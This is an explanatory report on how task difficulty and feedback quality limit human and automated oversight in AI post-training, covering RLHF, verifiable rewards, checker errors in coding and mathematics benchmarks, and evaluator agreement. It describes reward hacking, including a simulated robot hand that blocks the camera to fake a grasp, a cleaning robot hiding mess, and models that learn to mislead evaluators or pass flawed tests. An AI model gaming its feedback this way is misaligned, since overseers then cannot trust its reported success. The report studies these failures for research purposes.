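# How task difficulty and feedback quality decide whether human oversight can train AI behaviour

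## How does feedback train an AI model, and where does task difficulty come in?

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to continue passages from a very large body of writing. At that stage, it has not been trained specifically to answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows one such model continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and some facts about the calendar. A model with further training answers in two sentences and stops.

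Developers call the further training post-training, and much of it uses feedback. The model's output is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The score may come from a human evaluator, a checker (a program such as a set of unit tests or an answer key), or a model judge (a second language model). The algorithm uses only the score, so if an evaluator passes a wrong answer, training makes wrong answers of that kind more common. Task difficulty matters because hard tasks tend to take a lot of effort to score accurately, and scores given with little effort tend to be wrong.

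Lambert divides post-training into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates written examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains it on whether its answers pass a check.

### How RLHF and RLVR work

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the approach on video games and simulated robots. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) then described it in three steps for language models, using the task of summarizing Reddit posts.

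The researchers first asked evaluators to read a post and two summaries of it, then pick the better summary. The researchers asked for comparisons because Christiano and colleagues had found that consistent comparisons are much easier for people to give than consistent absolute scores.

The next step was to fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a post and a summary and returns a number, r. An assumption about how people choose ties the numbers to the judgements:

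P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two summaries have equal numbers, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and if one leads by 2, its chance is about 88 per cent. Fitting the network means adjusting it to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues compare the arithmetic to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

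Then came the reinforcement learning. The language model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scores well. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty from each score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here x is the post and y is the summary. π_RL(y|x) is the probability the model now gives that summary, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability it gave before this step began, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty lowers the score of a summary that the old model would hardly ever have written. One purpose is to keep the output close to the kind of summary the reward model was trained on, because its scores mean little for other kinds.

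Evaluators preferred the summaries of a fairly small model trained with this procedure to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only imitated examples, the figure was 43 per cent.

The reward model saves labour, because reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people can supply. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1 per cent of what their programs did. However, the language model then learns from predicted human judgements rather than actual ones, and Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

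Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) still uses reinforcement learning, but without a reward model to predict human judgments. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, replaces the reward model with a verification function. When the model answers a mathematics problem, the function compares the answer with the key, and the model earns a fixed reward if they match and zero if they do not. The same method works for instructions when a program can check that they were followed. People don't have to judge individual answers, but they do have to write the key or the tests beforehand, so the method only works for tasks that have them.

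### What the designer wants, what evaluators say, and what training uses

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easily confused because each can be called "reward".

The intended reward is what the designer actually wants, such as a correct program. Checking whether an output meets it usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale. Researchers do this for small samples, and record whether each output is correct. These records are called gold labels and are used mainly to test evaluators and checkers.

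The human reward is the judgement evaluators give in practice, usually working alone and under time pressure. Under these conditions, people take shortcuts and overlook subtle errors. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which evaluators approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

The training reward is the automatic stand-in that the algorithm uses. In RLHF it normally comes from a reward model. Because this model learns from the human reward, it reproduces the evaluators' weaknesses and can add mistakes of its own. In RLVR the checker supplies the training reward directly.

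An office-cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the differences. Its designer would like to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. That is the intended reward, but nobody can spend those hours on every training run. Asking whether the user seems happy on walking in is quicker and gives something like the human reward. Checking for visible dirt on the floor is quicker still, and a camera can do it, so it can serve as the training reward. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug scores perfectly on visible dirt and probably pleases the user at the door, and it fails only when someone lifts the rug. A robot that throws out a stray mobile phone along with the sweet wrappers also does well on both checks, until the owner looks for the phone. Researchers use the term "reward hacking"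 for scoring highly on the reward without doing the intended task.

A reward model can fail to capture the whole objective even when the feedback is accurate. In one test, Christiano and colleagues generated comparisons from the game's true score, so the comparisons contained no human error. When the researchers gathered them all at the start of training, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the objective, and the program playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. People can spot a failure like that by watching, and fresh comparisons during training help correct it. A mismatch between human feedback and the intended goal is worse, because the people who would have to notice the failure are the ones who approve of it. Wen and colleagues report that RLHF raised human approval of a model's answers while barely changing how many were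 correct.

Research on summaries ran into this kind of gap early. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which the hired evaluators rated the model's summaries highly but the researchers thought them fairly poor. In their own project, they gave evaluators detailed instructions, set up a shared chat room and regularly checked the evaluators' work. Evaluators then agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of comparisons. The researchers agreed with one another on only 73 per cent, so the intended reward for summaries is itself unclear, and beyond a certain point the evaluators had no firm standard to meet.

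### Doing a task and judging the result

"Difficult" can mean that a task is hard to do, or that the result is hard to judge. Only the second kind of difficulty directly makes feedback worse, and a task can have much more of one kind than the other.

The best-known case in favour of human feedback is a backflip, which Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot to perform. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's account of this joint work with DeepMind, calls the movement "simple to judge but challenging to specify". A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip, without needing to know which joint should move when. The robot learned from about 900 of these choices, made in less than an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for a good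 backflip by hand. A robot trained with that formula also flipped, but less elegantly.

In a related case, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared on screen to be holding it. Evaluators approved, and training reinforced the pose. The robot did not need to intend to deceive anyone, because the evaluators could not see depth and rewarded a pose that looked like a grasp as they would have rewarded a real one. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people estimate distance, which made the task easier to judge without changing how hard it was for the robot.

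Another result from the same research comes closer to a controlled experiment, because the source of the judgements changed while the game stayed equally hard to play. On the video game Qbert, the method eventually performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning when the comparisons came from the true game score. When they came from people, it never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect this is because short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch. They had a single run with human feedback, so the result is only a hint.

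Jan Leike, who co-authored the backflip work and later co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, thinks judging is generally easier than doing. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, he points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and that buyers can choose between smartphones they could not build. He concedes that there are exceptions. For example, it is easier to sign your own name than to tell whether a given scribble is your signature.

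The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do, and of tasks that are not. A finished sudoku takes moments to check, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet proposed in one sentence could take years to test. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. For example, a competition problem that is slow to check from scratch becomes trivial to check with an answer key. The difficulty of judging an answer therefore depends partly on the task and partly on what the evaluator has been given.

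### The properties of feedback

Several properties determine how useful a score is for training. The first is accuracy, which is how often the score agrees with the gold label. A score can err by accepting a wrong output (a false positive) or rejecting a right one (a false negative), and overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these errors.

The cost of human feedback was already an issue in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari game took about $25 of computing and $36 of human comparisons, based on five hours at the US minimum wage. A layperson could make each comparison in a few seconds, so a judgement that takes an expert an afternoon would cost far more. Delay can also rule feedback out, even when it is affordable. A training algorithm that needs thousands of scores cannot wait years for each one, as it would have to with the diet.

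Feedback also varies in detail. One choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, which is why OpenAI could say it taught the backflip with 900 bits. A checker that returns only "right" or "wrong" also gives at most one bit, and neither kind of feedback shows which line of a long answer is wrong.

The remaining property is the pattern of the errors. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10 per cent chance that an evaluator answers at random, however obvious the choice, which means one mistake in twenty on the easiest comparisons. These errors are random because they depend on nothing in the output except whether it is correct. Systematic errors follow some other feature of the task or the output, which in the robot hand example was the camera's line of sight. Adding evaluators would have averaged out the random errors, but more people looking through the same camera would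 have approved the same false grasp. A model can also learn to produce whatever feature causes a systematic error.

Wei proposes a similar list of properties (agreed truth, speed, scale, low noise, and a graded score) and bases a "verifier's law" on it: the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has since solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks without these properties struggle to become popular. This weakens his argument, because it leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks on which the law could have failed.

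### Scalable oversight and the limit of human judgement

Amodei and colleagues named this problem "scalable oversight" in 2016, listing it as one of five practical problems in AI safety. They meant a situation in which the designer has a sound way of evaluating the system, but one that takes too much time or money to use often. The cleaning robot is an example, since a few hours of inspection would show how well it had cleaned. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Askell and colleagues, 2022) defines the term as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. This problem is harder because there may be no person who can supply the intended reward, even occasionally.

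People still use the term in different ways. BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses, offers its own definition but warns that the field has no clear consensus on what the term covers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that methods under this heading have made progress in limited settings, but that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

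Leike's talk uses a graph of task difficulty against AI progress to explain why the problem should grow. As AI improves, it can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it, because better models do not by themselves make people better evaluators. Leike expects RLHF to start failing around the point where the two curves cross. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) said most chatbot answers of that time were still before this point. People hired to read them could usually tell whether they were good, but he added that "eventually that won't be true anymore."

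The graph is a sketch without units or data. It puts difficulty on a single axis, although a task can be very hard to do and easy to judge. It also shows a sharp crossing, although accuracy may well fall gradually. The level line can move too. The white lines in the grasping scene raised it for one task, and Leike hopes AI assistants will raise it for many. The curves also cross at different places for different tasks. A chess program can play far better than any human, but anyone who knows the rules can still see who won. Leike told his audience he did not know whether people have a good system at all for working out what is good in economic policy.

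## For which tasks is feedback cheap and reliable, and for which is it costly or wrong?

An economic policy is harder to judge than a chess game for two reasons that are easy to confuse. Economists share no standard for a good policy that settles the question the way the rules of chess settle who won. People can also misjudge a policy for decades, which doesn't happen with a chess result.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Examples include proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Tasks can fall anywhere between these extremes.

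A task is hard to supervise when people's judgement of the output is systematically flawed. A task can be fuzzy without being hard to supervise. For example, nobody can write a rule that identifies the buses in every possible photograph, but people can easily tell whether a photograph shows a bus, so a model trained on their answers gets good feedback.

Drawing conclusions from research is fuzzy and hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled through. Most physicists accepted it without supporting evidence. If they had scored a model's answers in 1880, training would have made the model more likely to assume an aether. Physicists eventually abandoned the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, but a training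 run cannot wait that long for correct feedback.

Reliable feedback can still be expensive. Specialists who carefully read a long mathematical proof will usually agree on whether it works, but reading it may take them days. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares splitting tasks into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify" with splitting birds into ravens and non-ravens, since the second group contains many different kinds. A reader commenting on the post predicts that AI will automate tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than the other kinds. That seems plausible, because a developer can pay for good feedback on an expensive task, but paying more does not correct a mistake that all the evaluators make.

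### Eight tasks compared

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic scoring. The percentages below for answer keys and tests come from that survey, and the figure for short summaries comes from Stiennon and colleagues.

| Task | Kind | Who or what can judge it | Rough time or cost of one judgement | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with an answer key | Crisp | A checker | Well under a second, once someone has written the key | Rejects a right answer in an unexpected form (10.4% of right answers on one set of mathematics problems) |
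| Code with tests | Crisp, as far as the tests go | A checker | Seconds to minutes of computing, once someone has written the tests | Accepts a wrong program (a deliberate search found one for 28.5% of sampled tasks) |
| Formal proof | Crisp | A proof-checking program | Computing time, plus the work of writing the proof formally | Accepts a valid proof of a statement that does not say what its author meant |
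| Informal proof | Crisp but expensive | A specialist in that field | Hours to days | Misses a gap in a convincing argument |
| Short summary | Fuzzy | Anyone who has read the original | Minutes | Evaluators disagree about what is better (researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons) |
| Book summary | Fuzzy | Someone who has read the book | Hours, mostly spent reading | Misses an omission or an invented detail |
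| Medical advice | Fuzzy, and sometimes hard to supervise | A doctor, or the patient's later health | Minutes for an opinion, months or years for an outcome | Approves advice that fits current practice but does not help |
| Research conclusion | Fuzzy and hard to supervise | Specialists, and later experiments | Days for an opinion, years for a retest | Shares an assumption that the whole field has wrong |

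Summaries become harder to judge as the source text gets longer, even though the standard for a good summary stays the same. An evaluator can read a Reddit post and compare two summaries of it in a few minutes. For a novel, the evaluator has to spend hours reading first or else judge the summaries on how plausible they sound. A person who has read the novel once can judge many summaries of it, but that doesn't save time for a developer who wants feedback on thousands of different books.

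A doctor can quickly say whether medical advice agrees with accepted practice, but it may take months to find out whether the advice helps the patient. Even then, one patient's recovery is weak evidence that the advice helped, because many patients recover anyway.

Easy checks often cover only part of a task. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists several, such as running a program, redoing a sum with a calculator and clicking on a link to see whether the model invented it. Clicking shows that the page exists, but someone has to read it to find out whether it supports the model's claim.

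### Is checking easier than doing?

Wei thinks that checking a solution is often much easier than producing one. He writes that a team of engineers needs years to build a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly tell whether it is working. Answering a question in BrowseComp, a set of web-research puzzles, can require visiting hundreds of websites, but confirming a proposed answer is often much quicker. Wei also describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses solutions and checks them on a large scale. It has worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size.

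It is easier to show that something works on one occasion than to show that nothing is wrong with it. A program can confirm that the eleven hexagons fit inside a larger hexagon and measure the larger hexagon around them, but this does not prove that no smaller one would work. AlphaEvolve doesn't need that proof, because its search only requires comparing the sizes of two arrangements. The difference matters more for a website, where a layperson can see that the photographs load but not whether the site keeps passwords safe or could handle ten million visitors at once.

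Computer science offers some support for Wei. A large class of problems, called NP, consists of problems for which a computer can always check a proposed solution quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of them take far longer to solve than to check. However, a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so NP is not evidence that checking is easy in general.

For problems outside NP, producing an output can be easier than checking it. Writing a short program that stops is easy, but no procedure can tell for every possible program whether it will stop. In a milder case, a computer can multiply two very large primes in an instant, but someone who sees only the product would find it very hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If they are also given the primes, they can check quickly. An output is therefore easier to check when it comes with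 the right evidence.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth attributes to Paul Christiano the view that solutions are generally easy to verify, and gives that view almost no chance of being right. Wentworth argues that people often miss faults in everyday life. He expects that if he studied his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find a fault he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such faults, because they do not affect what people buy.

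His best-known example comes from an earlier post, *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*. Amazon customers gave a portable air conditioner an average of 4.7 stars out of 5, although it has only one hose. The machine takes air from the room, heats part of it and blows that part out of the window, so warm air from outside leaks in to replace it. Buyers can feel the cold air from the front but are less likely to notice the leak.

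This evidence does not justify Wentworth's near-certainty. He has one detailed example and a prediction about the rest of his house, and he agrees that testing the prediction would take considerable resources. A commenter on the post reports the opposite experience, in which learning about popular products mostly revealed good features. The commenter also argues that buyers have little time for research and can make a good purchase without finding every fault. This argument is fair for shopping but less reassuring for training, because a training algorithm, like a manufacturer, gets no signal about faults that its evaluators overlook.

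Other examples in the discussion of Wentworth's post involve flaws that inspecting the output would not reveal. A reader can search a biology paper for signs of bad statistics, but often cannot tell from that one paper whether the result is correct. When a hundred people each make one part of a product and the product fails at launch, finding out whose part was faulty may take a large investigation. An evaluator who scores a model's contribution to a long project could face the same problem.

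Wei and Wentworth are partly describing different tasks. Most of Wei's examples have flaws that are visible as soon as someone looks, while the flaws in Wentworth's examples show up late, or only to someone who knows where to look. Neither has a representative sample of tasks, so their examples cannot show which kind is more common.

Checking is harder still when the author hides a flaw on purpose, because the flaw could be anywhere and the reviewer has to search the whole work. The author can also stick to familiar material, which the reviewer may not understand. Reviewers can defend themselves by rejecting anything they cannot follow and asking for a simpler version. In training, they could give confusing outputs a low score. This does not catch outputs that look clear but are wrong, which one participant in the discussion considers the dangerous kind, though rare with a good reviewer.

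A reviewer who is told where to look has a much easier job. Proving that a program has no security hole is very hard, but someone who finds one can prove it exists by breaking in. Several methods of AI-assisted evaluation depend on this difference.

### How answer keys and tests go wrong

Answer keys and tests tend to produce different kinds of error. An answer key usually records an answer in one form, but a right answer can take many forms, so most errors from answer keys are false negatives. For example, a simple checker that expects "1/2" may reject "0.5".

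Gupta and Joshi report that when rule-based checkers accept a mathematics answer, it is right at least 99 per cent of the time. The same checkers reject 7 to 14 per cent of right answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42 to 65 per cent of right answers, perhaps because those answers are less often a single number. Researchers found that 38.5 per cent of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and had usually been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

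Small choices in setting up an answer checker greatly change how many correct answers it accepts. Researchers rewrote correct answers in mathematically equivalent forms and ran them through four configurations of widely used checkers. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8 per cent of them and the most lenient 95.2 per cent. Checkers sometimes accept wrong answers too. One checker accepted any answer that was off by one, provided the correct answer was at least 10,000.

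Tests for programs usually have the opposite fault: they pass wrong programs, because a program has to work on every input it might receive and tests try only a few. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, 80 times as many tests, the measured success of models fell by up to 28.9 per cent. In a separate experiment, an automated attacker tried to write incorrect repairs that would still pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software-repair tasks. It succeeded on 18.4 per cent of sampled tasks at the first attempt, and on 28.5 per cent when it could keep trying. These figures show how often a wrong repair could pass, and ordinary models submit such repairs less often.

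Longer tests can reject correct programs. On another set of programming exercises, researchers inspected programs that had passed the original tests but failed the longer ones, and found that only about half were wrong. Of the tests that language models wrote for software repairs, 61.9 per cent were defective and rejected even the known correct repair. Gupta and Joshi conclude that what a checker examines and who built it matter more than whether it is an answer key or a test suite. They also find that wrongly accepting an output affects training differently from wrongly rejecting one, because a model can learn to produce wrong outputs that a checker accepts.

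### Checkers for harder tasks

As tasks get harder, building a correct checker takes more work, even if the checker is still easy to run. The best evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Their answer keys and tests work the same way as those used for training, and several organisations have since checked them for errors.

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real problem reported in an open-source Python project. A model reads the report and changes the code, and hidden tests decide whether the change works. In 2024, OpenAI tried to make these tests reliable by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and it kept 500.

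OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4 per cent of these tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details of the solution that the description did not. For example, one test tried to load a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three.

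The 59.4 per cent error rate applies to the 138 tasks that OpenAI reviewed, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. Bad tests are one reason a strong model fails, so this is not the rate for the whole benchmark. About 82 tasks were flawed, or 16 per cent of the full 500, and there may be others among the tasks that OpenAI did not review. The selection also helps explain why the review found mostly false negatives, although tests usually produce false positives. A task whose tests accept wrong repairs would look solved, so it would be unlikely to be among the 138.

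OpenAI also found that some models had seen the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's release notes. In such cases, the tests reward memorization as well as programming skill.

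OpenAI then recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and a public set of 731, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4 per cent of the public set. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 to be broken, or 34.1 per cent.

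The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete repairs pass. Engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agent review. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass.

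The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3 per cent. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 percentage points of that rate, so at least 10 points must come from broken ones. On those tasks, the models may have guessed what the tests checked for, remembered it, or submitted incomplete repairs that the tests failed to catch. A pass on a broken task is therefore weak evidence that the repair was right.

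FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, has had similar trouble. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. Scoring is quick because the model submits a short program that has to produce the answer within 30 seconds. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42 per cent. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

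Errors were no more common in FrontierMath's hardest tier than in its three easier tiers. Epoch's counts imply that it corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in the easier tiers (43 per cent) and 19 of the 50 in the hardest (38 per cent). But it removed 14 per cent of the hardest problems outright, compared with less than 2 per cent of the others. This suggests that errors in very hard problems are harder to fix, although 50 problems is a small sample.

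A comparison with easier benchmarks further supports the idea that checkers get worse as tasks get harder. Gupta and Joshi report that 11 per cent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, whose exercises are short, are wrong. The tasks and review methods differ too much for a precise comparison with FrontierMath's 42 per cent. The trend also makes sense, since few people can check an answer that takes a specialist days to find.

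AI can also help repair checkers. AI systems helped find the errors in FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro, and OpenAI thinks benchmark flaws are easier to detect now than they were a short time ago. People still made the final decisions in these reviews.

### Formal proof as feedback

Ordinary mathematical proofs are written for people and leave out steps that a specialist can fill in, so checking them takes a lot of expert time. In February 2026, OpenAI tried a model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems from leading mathematicians. At least a couple of the problems had been open for years before their authors solved them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness on such problems is "hard to establish without expert review". A developer could not use this kind of review to score thousands of attempts a day.

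A formal proof can be checked without a specialist. Its author writes the statement and every step in a precise language, such as that of the program Lean. A small part of Lean, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier steps. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. Because the check gives a clear yes or no, it can serve directly as a reward in RLVR. Someone still has to translate the proof into Lean, though models can now do some of this work.

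In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved ten research problems with an early version of its Astra model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the company's prices. People worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result.

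Lean can only certify the formal statement it receives. Suppose someone wants to prove a fact about every number greater than 5 but accidentally writes "every number greater than 5 and less than 3". No such number exists, so the statement is true whatever it claims about those numbers, and Lean will accept a one-line proof. Real mistakes are harder to see. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 flaws in five formal-proof benchmarks, with 398 of the flaws confirmed by mechanical proof. Some statements were empty like the one above, which made models look better than they were, and others were impossible to prove, which made models look worse.

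Automatically translating answers into formal statements introduces errors. One system in their survey translates a model's answers this way and then tries to prove the resulting statements. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5 per cent were right, so about one in six was wrong despite having a proof. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This is usually much less work than reading the whole proof, although in research mathematics the definitions behind a statement can be long.

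A correct proof can also fall short of what the designer wanted. Experts spent days going through OpenAI's nearly 250-page paper on the ten problems. According to Scientific American, they found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Lean could not detect the missing citations, because it checks whether a theorem follows, not who thought of it first. People who knew the literature still had to judge whether the results were new.

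Formal proof is harder to use outside mathematics because someone first has to state exactly what a good output is. One example in the discussion of Wentworth's post is a customer who wants to prove that a large piece of code from a contractor does the right thing. Tools for this exist, but describing the right thing in a formal language can take as much work as writing the code. Nobody knows how to write such a description for a book summary or medical advice, so training has to rely on the judgement of people or other models.

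## How accurate are human and AI judges as tasks get harder?

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only where they have gold labels, and most gold labels are for questions with one definite answer. For summaries, reports and other fuzzy tasks, they usually measure agreement, which is how often two evaluators make the same choice. Agreement is easier to measure but weaker evidence of accuracy, because both evaluators can make the same mistake.

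### How often people agree

Early work on RLHF found low agreement between human judges. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues hired labellers to read a Reddit post and pick the best of four summaries. Two of the researchers then answered a sample of the same questions. The researchers agreed with each other 61 per cent of the time, two labellers agreed 46 per cent of the time, and a researcher and a labeller agreed 38 per cent of the time. Picking at random would produce 25 per cent agreement.

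Agreement was no better on the simpler-sounding task of picking the happiest of four ways to continue a passage from a book. Researchers agreed on 62 per cent of these choices and labellers on 38 per cent. Ziegler and colleagues put much of the disagreement down to ambiguity. For example, all four summaries of a text may have faults, and honest people differ on whether leaving out an important point is worse than repeating one.

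The follow-up project by Stiennon and colleagues used the same kind of Reddit posts, and there evaluators agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time. That figure is not directly comparable with 38 per cent, because the follow-up offered two summaries instead of four, so guessing alone would give 50 per cent. A rough correction is to ask how far each result gets from guessing to perfect agreement:

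(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

On this scale, agreement between evaluators and researchers rose from 17 per cent in the first project to 54 per cent in the second, while agreement among the researchers barely changed (48 and 46 per cent). The correction is crude, since the competing summaries may have been closer in quality in one project than in the other, but that would also have changed the researchers' agreement with one another. More likely, the task stayed about as ambiguous as before, and better instructions and closer checks on the evaluators' work raised their agreement with the researchers.

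Professionals also disagree about professional work, even when they have plenty of time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing slides, spreadsheets and reports. The tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average. Experts in each occupation compared finished pieces of work without being told who had made them. Each comparison took them over an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71 per cent of the time.

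OpenAI also trained an automated grader for these tasks, which agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time, almost as often as the experts agreed with each other. These agreement rates do not measure how often the grader or the experts picked the better piece of work.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that two evaluators agree on 71 per cent of them. Exactly one evaluator is right on each of the other 29 per cent, but both may be right or both wrong when they agree. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 14.5 to 85.5 per cent.

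A more precise estimate needs an assumption about their mistakes. If both evaluators are right with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

and p is about 82 per cent, assuming they do better than guessing. Evaluators who share a habit or a blind spot can have the same agreement rate with much lower accuracy.

Ziegler and colleagues' labellers seem to have shared a strong preference for summaries that copied sentences from the original text. They preferred a copy of the text's first three sentences to a human-written summary for 97 per cent of Reddit posts and 89 per cent of news articles. A model trained on the labellers' choices also mostly copied whole sentences, and labellers preferred its summaries to the human ones for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. Each of these results came from a majority vote of three labellers,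 so voting did not remove the preference.

The labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and spotting one is much quicker than checking a paraphrase, so favouring them was a shortcut that partly worked. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model that had learned to imitate human summaries. But the researchers had wanted a model that could summarise in its own words, and concluded that the labellers were judging something else.

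The agreement rates fit this explanation only weakly. On Reddit summaries, labellers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers (46 versus 38 per cent), as they would if they all used the same shortcut. On the happiest-continuation task, where copying didn't help, they agreed with each other less often than with the researchers (38 versus 44 per cent). The margins of error are up to five percentage points, so the difference on either task could partly be chance.

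Copying can also win approval for a poor answer, like the assertiveness, flattery and length in the studies that Wen and colleagues cite. GDPval offers some newer evidence that presentation matters to specialists too. Experts rated 47.6 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than a human professional's, the highest share for any model tested. Claude was strongest on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on following instructions and calculating correctly. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to check its work more carefully, including how its files looked on the page, its win rate rose by five percentage points.

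The experts were not necessarily wrong, since a client may reasonably care about layout. But a model trained on such preferences could be rewarded for a neat spreadsheet even when the total is wrong.

### Expertise and time

The clearest measurement of expertise comes from GPQA (2023), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that people who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field answered 65 per cent correctly, or 74 per cent after adjusting for errors the experts identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34 per cent, although they spent over 30 minutes per question on average and could search the web freely. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent.

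These people were answering questions themselves, not judging someone else's answers. A judge also sees an explanation, which could reveal a mistake or make a wrong answer more convincing. But someone who cannot find the answer in half an hour has little to compare a proposed answer with, and may have to judge it by how plausible the explanation sounds.

The gap between experts and non-experts is probably larger on GPQA than on most scientific questions, because its questions were deliberately written so that a web search would not answer them. The gap is larger still on GPQA Diamond, a well-known subset of 198 questions. This subset includes only questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so it cannot show how much expertise usually helps.

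The table puts the results for people on the same scale. The last column shows them after the correction for guessing, which for GDPval assumes that experts rarely called a tie.

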